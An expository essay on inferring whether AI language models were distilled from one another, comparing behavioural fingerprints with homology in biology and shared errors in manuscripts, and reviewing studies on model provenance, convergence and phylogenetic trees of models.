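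In the same model, Darwin's rule holds for directional selection but fails for stabilising selection. Directional selection pushes a lineage towards a trait from wherever it starts, so a shared trait that spread this way is weaker evidence of common ancestry than a neutral trait, which makes no difference to survival. A harmful trait is stronger evidence than either. Stabilising selection keeps a lineage in the state it already has, which preserves the ancestor's state for longer and makes the trait better evidence than a neutral one. With 100 equally probable states, and changes half as frequent as they would be without selection, the likelihood ratio can reach 5.5 times that of a neutral trait. Sober and Steel suggest that this explains why the genetic code, the scheme by which cells translate genes into proteins, is good evidence of common ancestry although every organism needs it. They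 caution that other models of stabilising selection might give different results.

A useful trait can still be good evidence of common origin, provided that lineages do not all tend towards it. Checking its own working may raise any model's scores, so unrelated models could each acquire the habit. An arbitrary format for calling other software is better evidence. It is useful only because the software already expects it, and a developer starting afresh could have picked many others.

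### Shared mistakes in manuscripts

Before printing, scribes copied books by hand. To work out which manuscript came from which, scholars look for shared mistakes, a method Paolo Chiesa describes in Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020). A shared mistake shows that two manuscripts are closely related if scribes were unlikely to make it independently and unlikely to notice and correct it. Agreement in the correct wording doesn't show this, because both manuscripts may simply be accurate.

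Chiesa's example is a satire by the Roman writer Seneca, which survives in three main manuscripts. One has the correct *ac talibus*, but the other two have *actibus*, which makes no sense in the sentence. Chiesa concludes that these two descend from a lost copy that contained the mistake. They also share *nimium* in place of *mimum*, but he gives this little weight on its own because any scribe might replace an unfamiliar word with a familiar one. Scholars call the independent appearance of the same mistake polygenesis, the manuscript equivalent of homoplasy. According to the University of Helsinki's *Polygenesis*, it can happen by chance or because some circumstances make a particular mistake more likely.

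The distinction is hard to apply consistently. All three manuscripts have *fama* or *famam* where Seneca wrote *Fabam*, and Chiesa takes this as evidence that they share an ancestor. But this mistake also replaces a strange word with a familiar one, so by his own standard it is weak evidence. Every manuscript of the work also seems to lack the same large piece of text between chapters 7 and 8, which is better evidence of a shared ancestor.

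A scribe could also work from two manuscripts and use each to correct the other. The copy might contain no obvious mistakes, and an editor could take it for the best evidence of the original when it is the least informative. A developer who mixes answers from several teacher models and filters out the bad ones could hide a model's origins in much the same way.

A habit that good training tends to produce anyway is the AI equivalent of a correct reading. Some arbitrary marks in AI outputs are more like *actibus*, because nobody had a reason to add them and few people would notice them.

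### How common a habit is among unrelated models

Researchers can estimate how often student models pick up a habit by training some themselves. How often unrelated models share the habit is harder to establish. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses control models to address this problem. Its test uses only the models' answers to check whether one model was derived from another by fine-tuning or a similar adaptation. The test gives both models the same short random texts and counts how often they choose the same next token. No fixed percentage would prove a connection, so the suspected parent must agree with the suspected derivative significantly more often than any control does.

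They also avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue with "be", just as correct readings are ignored in manuscripts. Across two collections totalling more than 600 models, 90–95% of the derivations the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real ones. Those figures are for models that mostly inherited weights, so they can't be applied to distillation.

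The result depends on the choice of controls. Suppose 90% of students write "wait" in their working, compared with 40% of separately trained reasoning models and 2% of older chatbots. With the chatbots as controls, the ratio would be 45 and the 5% prior would rise to 70%. With the reasoning models, the prior would rise to only 11%. Nikolić and colleagues warn that badly matched controls can make their test unreliable, and that models trained on similar data may overlap enough to cause false positives. Contamination can instead make the evidence of copying look too weak. If some controls have learned the teacher's answers from the web, the habit will look more common among unrelated models than it is.

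Very low rates are difficult to measure. If an auditor checks 50 unrelated models and none has the habit, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If half of students have the habit, the likelihood ratio could then be as low as about 9, which would raise the 5% prior to only 31%. Too few developers train large models from scratch for anyone to show a rate of 0.1% by counting models. Such a claim needs an argument about how the habit arises, for instance that it is one arbitrary choice among thousands.

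### Many habits and many possible teachers

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. Darwin thought trivial traits were good evidence of common descent when several occurred together in species with very different ways of life. Ten shared habits with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 each have a combined ratio of 2.25¹⁰, or about 3,300, which raises a 5% prior to more than 99%.

That calculation is correct only if the habits are independent, both among students and among unrelated models. If the ten always occur together, the last nine add no evidence and the probability stays at 11%. The traits that go with warm blood misled biologists for this reason. Reasoning models might likewise write "wait", number their steps, and check the answer at the end because one kind of training encourages all three.

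Most real cases will fall in between. Suppose 80% of unrelated models with the first habit also have the second, compared with 95% of students with the first habit. The second habit then multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.8, or 1.19. If each later habit did the same, the ratio for all ten would be about 11 and the probability would be 36%. To find these factors, an auditor has to measure how often habits occur together in unrelated models. Darwin's condition that the species should live differently is a rough substitute for this measurement, because a single shared pressure is less likely to explain the whole set of traits in species that live differently.

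An auditor who compares a suspect with many possible teachers is more likely to find a false match. If a test has a 1% chance of wrongly matching any one innocent teacher, the chance of at least one false match among 20 is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, assuming the errors are independent. They may well not be, since all 20 tests involve the same suspect, but the chance cannot exceed 20% in any case. Lowering the error rate to 0.05% per teacher brings the overall chance back to about 1%, but the test then misses more real teachers.

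*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a procedure for a pool that may contain several true sources. It first assumes that all the candidates are, on average, equally distant from the suspect. If the closest one is significantly closer than this assumption predicts, the procedure sets it aside as a likely source and tests the rest again. But a candidate could also be closer because its developer used similar data or rewards, so attributing the difference to copying requires further argument.

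Checking many habits makes a coincidental match more likely, just as checking many teachers does. Suppose a teacher has 1,000 odd habits, each found in 0.1% of unrelated models and half of the teacher's students. If the habits are independent, an unrelated model has a 63% chance of sharing at least one. An accuser who reports only that match, with its likelihood ratio of 500, badly overstates the case. Reporting how many habits were checked corrects this, because an unrelated model should share about one of the 1,000 and a student about 500.

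### Which model came first

Even a very high likelihood ratio does not show whether model A learned from B, B learned from A, or both learned from C. The distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A, so a measure of similarity gives no direction. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Witness Overlap* that many tests of model origins have this limitation, although researchers present them as tests of whether a suspect model came from a known source. The auditor supplies the direction by assuming which model was the source.

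Manuscript scholars and biologists both draw unrooted trees, which show how close items are to each other but not where the tree began. According to Pinna, Bockmann and Bagils (2016), in *Unrooted trees discovered independently in philology and phylogenetics*, the two fields arrived at the idea separately, so the method is an example of convergence. The University of Helsinki's *Polarisation* lists the usual ways to add a direction: working out which of two readings gave rise to the other, using outside evidence about the manuscripts' history, or comparing the manuscripts with an outgroup.

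A shared mistake does not by itself show that two texts came from a common source, because one may be a copy of the other. The University of Helsinki's *Error, conjunctive* gives the example of three manuscripts of a commentary by Thomas Aquinas, two of which have *divina* where the sense requires *omnia*. To show that those two came from a lost manuscript, a scholar also has to find mistakes in each that the other lacks. This test works poorly for distillation, because a scribe tries to reproduce every word, whereas a student model picks up only some of its teacher's habits. A missing habit is therefore little evidence against a particular teacher.

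Dates are more helpful for working out which model learned from the other, because a model cannot have learned from one that did not yet exist. But release dates may not show the order, because companies use models internally before releasing them. Dates also cannot rule out that both learned from a third model. And sometimes each model contributed to the other's training, as with DeepSeek-V3 and the R1 series.

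If the weights are public, Li and colleagues can often tell which of two models was derived from the other by comparing both with a third model from the same family. They treat each model's weights as a point in space. Two models fine-tuned separately from one parent usually lie in quite different directions from it, because the two training runs changed the weights in different ways. But the parent and sibling lie in roughly similar directions from either child, because moving towards either one means undoing that child's own training. If the two training runs changed the weights by equal amounts and at right angles, the angle between the other two models is 90° at the parent (cosine 0) and 45° at each child (cosine 0.71). The test picks the model with the lower cosine as the parent.

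In 176 language models from 16 families, this test identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions. The researchers took the true relationships from what developers had declared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so the figure is only as reliable as those declarations. The test can also give the wrong answer if both children changed in much the same way, which for changes of equal size means a cosine above 0.5 between them. The test cannot be used on a student that learned from another model's text but was built on different weights, which is the situation in most accusations of distillation.

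### The homoplasy argument

Critics of behavioural fingerprints can adapt Darwin's warning about adaptive traits to AI models:

1. Developers train their models under similar pressures.
2. Similar pressures produce similar behaviour.
3. Behavioural fingerprints rely on that behaviour.
4. Therefore, fingerprints cannot separate copying from convergence.

The premises do not support a conclusion as strong as "cannot". A habit that convergence has made common among unrelated models may still be more common among students, in which case it separates the two groups slightly, as with the ratio of 2.25. "Cannot" would be correct only if the habit were equally common in both groups. The premises do support the claim that a fingerprint made of such habits is weak evidence, but whether this applies to a real fingerprint has to be checked.

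Whether developers work under similar pressures depends on which benchmarks they aim at, what their reward systems score, and where their data and human graders come from. Training records would show these details, but developers publish only some of them. Two companies might both train on mathematics problems, but if one rewards only the final answer and the other also rewards clearly written steps, their models could write quite differently.

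An experiment could test whether similar pressures produce similar behaviour. Several teams would start from different base models, all trained on web text from before chatbots were common, and each team would run reinforcement learning with and without a reward for correct answers. Finding that "wait" became frequent in every rewarded model and in none of the others would be good evidence of convergence. R1-Zero is the closest example so far, but it is a single model, and contamination affected its base model.

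Such an experiment is useful because the lineages are known in advance. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) notes that biologists need a family tree to identify homoplasy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference* (2021), critics have accused biologists of circular reasoning because they infer the tree from the traits and then use the tree to interpret the traits. Training records would avoid this circularity for AI models. If a company accused of copying attributes the resemblance to convergence, it therefore needs its own evidence, such as records of where its training data came from.

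An auditor can test whether a fingerprint relies on converged behaviour by measuring how often each of its features occurs in unrelated models trained for the same tasks, removing the common features, and checking whether the rest still identify known students. The result may vary between fingerprints, because unrelated models are more likely to share some behaviours, such as checking an answer, than others, such as repeating an odd misspelling.

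Researchers could also test the conclusion directly by applying a fingerprint to known students and to unrelated models trained for the same tasks, then counting the matches in each group. This would be stronger evidence than evidence about any of the premises, because it measures the two rates that make up the likelihood ratio.

### What passes from teacher to student

Distillation differs from biological inheritance in what is passed on. Animals inherit genes, and their behaviour is only an indirect sign of those genes because it also varies with circumstances. In distillation, the student learns directly from the teacher's outputs, and an auditor can examine the same kind of text. Training makes the student more likely to reproduce every token in the teacher's answers, including those that serve no purpose. Weight inheritance is closer to the biological case, since a model inherits weights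 and its behaviour follows from them.

This difference makes fingerprints better evidence than the biological comparison suggests, but mainly for rare habits. If every student picked up the rare habit in the table, instead of half of them, its ratio would double from 500 to 1,000. If every student picked up the common habit, its ratio would rise only from 2.25 to 2.5, and the probability from 11% to 12%, because many unrelated models have that habit too.

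The same difference makes it harder to prove that anyone copied a model deliberately. Contamination can also pass on a habit, so a fingerprint could correctly identify where a habit came from even if the developer never distilled the model.

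## Why separately trained models come to behave alike

Models can share a habit even when none of their developers distilled a rival. The cause can be convergence, contamination, or training on the same documents. Only convergence is homoplasy in the strict sense.

### Similar answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 prompts that have many acceptable answers, taken from real requests to chatbots. They sampled 50 answers from each model to each prompt and compared them using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average score for each pair of different models was between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and when asked to describe a range of phone cases, both wrote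 "Elevate your iPhone with our".

For comparison, the researchers reported a score of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. This is a poor baseline because most of those pairs answer different questions, and the current version of the paper says that it is not a matched one. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) calculates a stricter baseline from the original answers of 43 models. It pairs answers that give different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median score was still 0.70 to 0.72, so two models could score 0.71 merely because they were answering the same question.

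Some excess similarity remained. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of the pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the different-idea pairs, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues separated the ideas. But Jiang and colleagues' test paired answers from the same model, so it shows that models repeat themselves, not that different models resemble each other.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two groups of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the images in the answers from the 43 models, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so the models' agreement may simply reflect how people write.

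*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 models in five families with answers from human volunteers. It used 390 prompts in 13 languages, with about three human answers per prompt. The average similarity was 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. The models were more alike than the people in every language except Basque. However, the models' answers were about four times as long, which could affect the scores. The researchers checked for this by cutting every answer to 500 characters, but they report that check only for repetition within a single model. Models probably resemble each other modestly more than people do.

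### Shared mistakes

Matching correct answers, like matching correct readings in manuscripts, are weak evidence of a connection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. It uses published results from two leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions). On HELM, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected from random choice.

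Two unrelated models that miss the same question can agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose models that miss a question pick one tempting option 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time. Two unrelated models would then agree about 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates how strong this effect may be. On its benchmark, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because the option was attractive.

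Kim and colleagues also tested which pairs of models agreed most. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and a shared base architecture added 7.6. More accurate models agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for both factors. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added 5.5 points, more than the 2.2 points added by a shared developer.

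The pair that stands out on HELM is Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the whole set. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Tempting wrong options are unlikely to produce such close agreement, so an undisclosed connection is more plausible. The figure does not show what kind of connection it is or which direction it runs.

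Accuracy complicates these comparisons. Two unconnected models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA to remove this effect:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

To find the observed agreement on a question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. They then average over all questions. For chance agreement, let p₁ and p₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If every question has n options,

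chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ÷ (n − 1)

A CAPA of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracies would. If there are ten options and both models average 0.6, chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/9, or 0.378. An observed agreement of 0.6 then gives a CAPA of 0.36. Two models that average 0.9 would need an observed agreement of about 0.88 for the same score.

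Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. This was meant to keep distillation or continued training from distorting the result, but it does not rule out distillation between companies. CAPA rose with accuracy on both sets of questions, and the trend was stronger in models that had undergone instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. CAPA's chance term also assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options, so tempting options can raise CAPA just as they raise Kim and colleagues' figures. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, which makes difficulty an unlikely explanation for the trend. This does not rule out the effect of tempting options, because a question can be easy for most models and still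 have one very tempting wrong option.

Several papers found that models from different developers share errors about as much as related ones do. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers. Among the most capable commercial models, errors correlated at 0.42 on average between models from different companies and at 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on numerical estimation questions. Two models' average errors on each question correlated at roughly 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values, and pairs from the same family were not distinguishably closer than other pairs. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters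 in earlier work.

Errors that related and unrelated models share equally often are not evidence of lineage. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that some shared errors are evidence of lineage, but weaker evidence than an accuser might expect from the models' high overall agreement.

### Five possible causes

**Web text.** Developers pretrain on overlapping collections such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested whether a model already tends to give certain answers at the end of pretraining. They fine-tuned the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B on 950 ordinary examples, plus 30 metaphors that avoided the topics and images they planned to test. When they asked for a metaphor about time, the model still tended to compare time to a river.

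The researchers then tried to change the model's preferences. In one version, they added a single example for each of five topics that compared the topic to a food, such as time to a sandwich and nostalgia to a cupcake. The model learned none of these images, and 48% of its metaphors about time still used a river. When the added example used the image the model already preferred, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers, depending on the topic. Five to seven copies of the sandwich example were enough to teach the model the new image. Fine-tuning can therefore introduce a habit, but a small amount mostly strengthens existing ones.

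This suggests that much of the likeness comes from pretraining, although the experiment used only one base model. The frequency of an image in the pretraining text did not by itself predict which one the model would prefer. The likeness comes from shared source material if two developers used the same pages, but is closer to convergence if they used different pages whose human writers happened to like rivers. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which models trained on separate sets of pictures, such as faces, still developed similar internal representations. Training models on different documents may therefore not be enough to make them different.

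**Public fine-tuning sets.** The clearest experiment on this cause is in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned base models from Meta and Google on UltraChat, a public collection of dialogues written by ChatGPT. The accuracy of a program trained to distinguish the two models' answers fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They also fine-tuned two versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, one on answers from Meta's Llama and the other on answers from Google's Gemma. A program could tell these versions apart 98.9% of the time. In these tests, the fine-tuning data influenced style far more than the starting weights did.

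Two developers who train their models on UltraChat share training data, and because ChatGPT generated that data, both are also distilling ChatGPT. The resulting similarity between their models is homology, because both inherited it from the same teacher.

**Human raters and rewards.** After fine-tuning a model on examples, many developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed two openly documented training processes, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through this stage. The average distance between the two models' answers, measured with embeddings, fell from 0.252 to 0.172, then only slightly further, to 0.164, after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

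If the developers had hired separate raters who happened to like the same things, this would be convergence in the strict sense, because the models would have shared no text and nothing would have passed between them. If the developers had used the same ratings, it would be shared source material. If the same AI model had chosen the better answers for both, each would have inherited some of that model's preferences. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations, but both processes come from the Allen Institute for AI, which makes shared material more likely.

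**Benchmarks.** When developers keep whatever raises their scores on the same tests, their models converge. If the questions and answers leak into the training data, the likeness comes from shared source material instead. A model that repeatedly gives the wrong answers in a benchmark's answer key has probably seen the key, so these errors could help to distinguish the two causes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists common tests, overlapping data and shared base models as reasons why different company names don't prove that models are independent. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much likeness common benchmarks cause.

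**AI-written text on the web.** Jiang and colleagues name contamination, in which a model's training data includes other models' answers from the web, as one possible explanation for their results. A contaminated model should resemble whichever models have produced the most text there. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models, and the Qwen models that Alibaba offers as a service, tended to be more similar than others to models outside their own families. This could be because text from popular models contaminated the other models' training data, or because the GPT and Qwen models tend to give the most typical answer. DeepSeek has acknowledged that its pretraining data contained answers from OpenAI's models, which shows that contamination happens but not how much of the likeness it explains.

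### The search for independent models

The main objection to treating these similarities as convergence is that commercial developers may have trained their models on one another's outputs. Rawat and colleagues write that most leading models may already have been distilled from each other. For their own controlled experiments, they mainly chose teacher and student models from different American companies, reasoning that legal constraints limit copying between them. This is a reason to expect the models to be independent, but it does not prove that they are. If a company accused of copying responds that all models are alike, undisclosed copying may be part of the reason they are alike.

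Models with documented training data avoid this problem. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) studies Pythia, a family of models that researchers trained repeatedly from scratch on the same public text. Only the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training, including the starting weights, differed between runs. The text collection dates from 2020, before ChatGPT was released, and no model learned from another.

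The researchers compared five runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). At each point in a text, they measured how far apart two runs' probabilities for the next token were, using

KL divergence = Σ p(v) log [p(v) ÷ q(v)]

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the two runs give to token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two runs agree exactly.

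The training runs began almost alike because untrained models give every token nearly the same probability. They became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then diverged sharply as they began to use context, even though every run was still getting better at prediction. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started.

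The runs agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens they ended up further apart than before training. The runs were alike because they trained on the same text, but their differences show how much that text leaves to chance. If models with the same design and data do not reliably make the same rare choices, a match on such choices is better evidence of copying than a match on common ones. However, these models are tiny by current standards, and the larger ones converged again faster, so today's models might agree on more.

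Evidence of convergence in the strict sense would have to come from models trained on different data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) predicts that such models will still become alike in their representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally for each input. Huh and colleagues found that as image models and language models get larger, their representations become more similar in which items are close together and which are far apart. They proposed that all these models are approaching the same statistical description of reality.

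Comparing image models with language models reduces the problem of shared data, since one type learns from pictures and the other from text. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) found almost no similarity between untrained networks of the same design, so design alone does not explain the similarity between trained models. But the language models in that study were trained on overlapping web collections, and the paper leaves open how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared reality.

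Later tests have narrowed the original claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) retested it with a correction for chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), that work showed that similarity scores can rise by chance when models are larger or when many layers are compared. After the correction, the upward trend in measures of overall similarity largely disappeared. Larger models still agreed more on which items are nearest neighbours, but not on the exact distances between them. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues reply that the correction itself may have removed the trend, because it adjusts the highest score found across layers. They conclude that overall convergence remains an open question.

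Even if the hypothesis is correct, we can infer little from it about copying. Two models could both represent the concept of time as close to that of rivers and still write about time in recognisably different ways.

### Alike in content, distinct in form

Sun and colleagues showed that chat models can be recognised from their answers. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five 2024 models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. They then altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

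| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bold type | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice explains much of the classifier's accuracy in telling the models apart, since shuffling the words made little difference. ChatGPT often wrote "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used phrases such as "according to the text". But accuracy was still 91.4% after another model had reworded the answers, so the answers also differed in content. Because the researchers trained a new classifier on the reworded answers, this figure doesn't show that a classifier trained on ordinary answers could identify which model wrote a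 reworded one.

Qiu and colleagues explain how models can be so easy to tell apart when embeddings make them look alike. They compared 18 models on 25 measures, using at least 30 answers from each model to each of 279 prompts. For each measure they calculated the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same prompt, between answers from different models to the same prompt, and between answers drawn at random from all prompts and models. They combined these into one score:

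N = (random distance − different-model distance) ÷ (random distance − same-model distance)

An N of 1 means switching models changes the answer no more than asking the same model again, while an N of 0 means different models are as far apart as random pairs.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
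| Shared word sequences | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Type of closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

N exaggerates the contrast for openings and closings. Openings and closings depend little on the prompt, and most random pairs come from different models, so the second and third distances will be close however the models behave. The distances themselves are more reliable, and they support the same conclusion. Switching models raises the distance in overall meaning from 0.101 to 0.176, but raises the distance in openings almost fivefold.

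Suppose two models both compare time to a river. One answer opens with "Certainly!", adds a bold heading and ends by offering another metaphor, while the other is a single sentence. An embedding model will probably score the answers as similar because they share a subject and an idea, but a classifier can distinguish them by the opening alone.

Models differ in more than form. In *Machine individuality* (2026), models rated words on 14 psychological scales, including several for the senses. Agreement between models accounted for the largest part of the variation, 32.1%. But the best predictor of how a model departed from the others on one scale was how it departed on the other scales, so each model had a consistent pattern of its own.

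Qiu and colleagues compared models released between 2024 and 2026 by five developers and found that they had become more alike in content but less alike in form. The distance in overall meaning fell by 10%, while the distance in closings rose by 169%. Model sizes also changed over those years, so the figures don't show what caused the trend. In the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 comparison, many of the differences in form appeared during the first stage of fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. Distillation from text usually uses the same kind of training, so it will probably pass on a teacher's openings and closings, which unrelated models seldom share.

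A model can be recognisably different from another and still have learned from it. Sun and colleagues added Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of AI-generated text, to their five chat models. For each of the six, they trained a classifier on the other five and used it to classify the left-out model's answers. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT and 76.0% of DeepSeek's to Phi-4. Because the classifier had to choose one of the five, these figures show which model was the closest match, but not whether Grok or DeepSeek had learned from it.

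## Family trees built from model behaviour

The classifier that matched DeepSeek's answers to Phi-4 had only five models to choose from. Several research groups have measured the similarity between every pair of models in much larger collections, then used a program from biology to build family trees from the measurements. The trees often group models correctly by developer and base model, but it is less clear whether they can reveal distillation.

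### Prompts as genes

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a measure that geneticists use to compare populations. A gene can exist in several versions, called alleles, and each population has its own mix of them. *PhyloLM* treats each model as a population, each prompt as a gene, and the possible continuations of a prompt as that gene's alleles. If a model continues a prompt with "real" in 80% of attempts, that allele has a frequency of 0.8.

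The researchers made prompts by cutting off lines of mathematics and computer code somewhere between the 20th and 100th character. They wanted the models to disagree sometimes, because a prompt that every model continues the same way doesn't help tell them apart. Different models split text into tokens differently, so PhyloLM compares only the first four characters of each continuation. "Biden" counts as the same answer whether a model writes it as one token or as "Bi" and "den".

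The similarity of models A and B is

S(A, B) = Σ P_A(a|g) P_B(a|g) ÷ √[Σ P_A(a|g)² × Σ P_B(a|g)²]

where P_A(a|g) is the probability that model A continues prompt g with a, and each sum covers every continuation of every prompt. S is 1 if the two models have identical probabilities and 0 if they never give the same continuation. The distance between them is D = −log S. The table works this out for two invented models and two prompts.

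| Prompt | Continuation | Model A | Model B | A × B | A² | B² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let x be a" | "real" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| "Let x be a" | "posi" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| "We can now" | "prov" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "We can now" | "show" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "We can now" | "find" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | | 0.81 | 1.18 | 1.02 |

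The similarity is 0.81/√(1.18 × 1.02), or about 0.74, and the distance is −log 0.74, or about 0.30. In practice, Yax and colleagues settled on 128 prompts with 32 attempts at each, or 4,096 short queries per model.

A method called neighbour joining then builds the tree. It finds two models that are close to each other compared with their distances from the other models, joins them, and replaces them with a single point. It repeats this until all the models are connected.

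The researchers first tested PhyloLM on Mistral 7B and eight models descended from it, a family whose history is public. They ran it on the five models that had no descendants in the set. The tree built from the mathematics prompts matched the true history exactly. The code prompts produced the right branches but put the root in the wrong place, so the researchers drew trees without a root for larger collections.

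The full collection had 111 models with public weights and 45 closed ones. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear groups, and the tree separated the versions and sizes of Llama. But Falcon, OPT, Pythia and OpenAI's GPT-3 models were mixed together. Yax and colleagues list the base models of all four families as trained from scratch, so inherited weights cannot explain the mixture. The researchers suggest overlapping web text as the cause. Three later OpenAI models, including gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, were closest to a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen. The tree does not show whether OpenAI and Alibaba used similar data or whether one model was trained on another's answers.

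Closed models are also harder to compare. The researchers could get a plain continuation from only 14 of the 45, because the other services insert chat markers around the prompt. Given a scrap of a web page ending in "Close", two Llama models continued with "vote", while GPT-4 began "I'm". Part of the measured distance between such models comes from the service rather than the model, so the researchers drew a separate tree for chat models, in which Google's PaLM and Gemini shared a branch and Claude had its own.

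PhyloLM's distances can also predict benchmark scores. For model families the predictor had not seen, predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.68. This is useful for estimating a model's ability without running the benchmarks, but it makes tracing ancestry harder. The distances partly reflect ability, so two models may look related only because both are capable.

### What "LLM DNA" inherits

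Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compare whole answers instead of the first few characters. They define a model's DNA as a short list of numbers, τ, that preserves how differently models behave. If d(f₁, f₂) measures the difference between two models' outputs over all possible inputs, then for some fixed constants c₁ and c₂, with c₂ > c₁ > 0,

c₁ × d(f₁, f₂) ≤ ‖τ₁ − τ₂‖ ≤ c₂ × d(f₁, f₂)

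Because this "DNA" is a summary of a model's behaviour, models that behave alike must have similar DNA, and vice versa. The name is misleading, since an organism inherits its DNA and its traits follow from it.

The paper's inheritance theorem is that, for any small distance ε, the DNA of a model f₁ and a model f₂ derived from it will be less than ε apart if their behaviour differs by less than ε/c₂. The proof consists of substituting ε/c₂ into the right-hand side of the definition. It never uses the fact that f₂ came from f₁, so the theorem holds equally for two unrelated models that have converged. The paper also assumes, rather than shows, that fine-tuning or distillation keeps a model close to its source. It defines "evolution" as any change that moves a model's behaviour by less than a set amount, so the theorem doesn't cover a student that has moved further.

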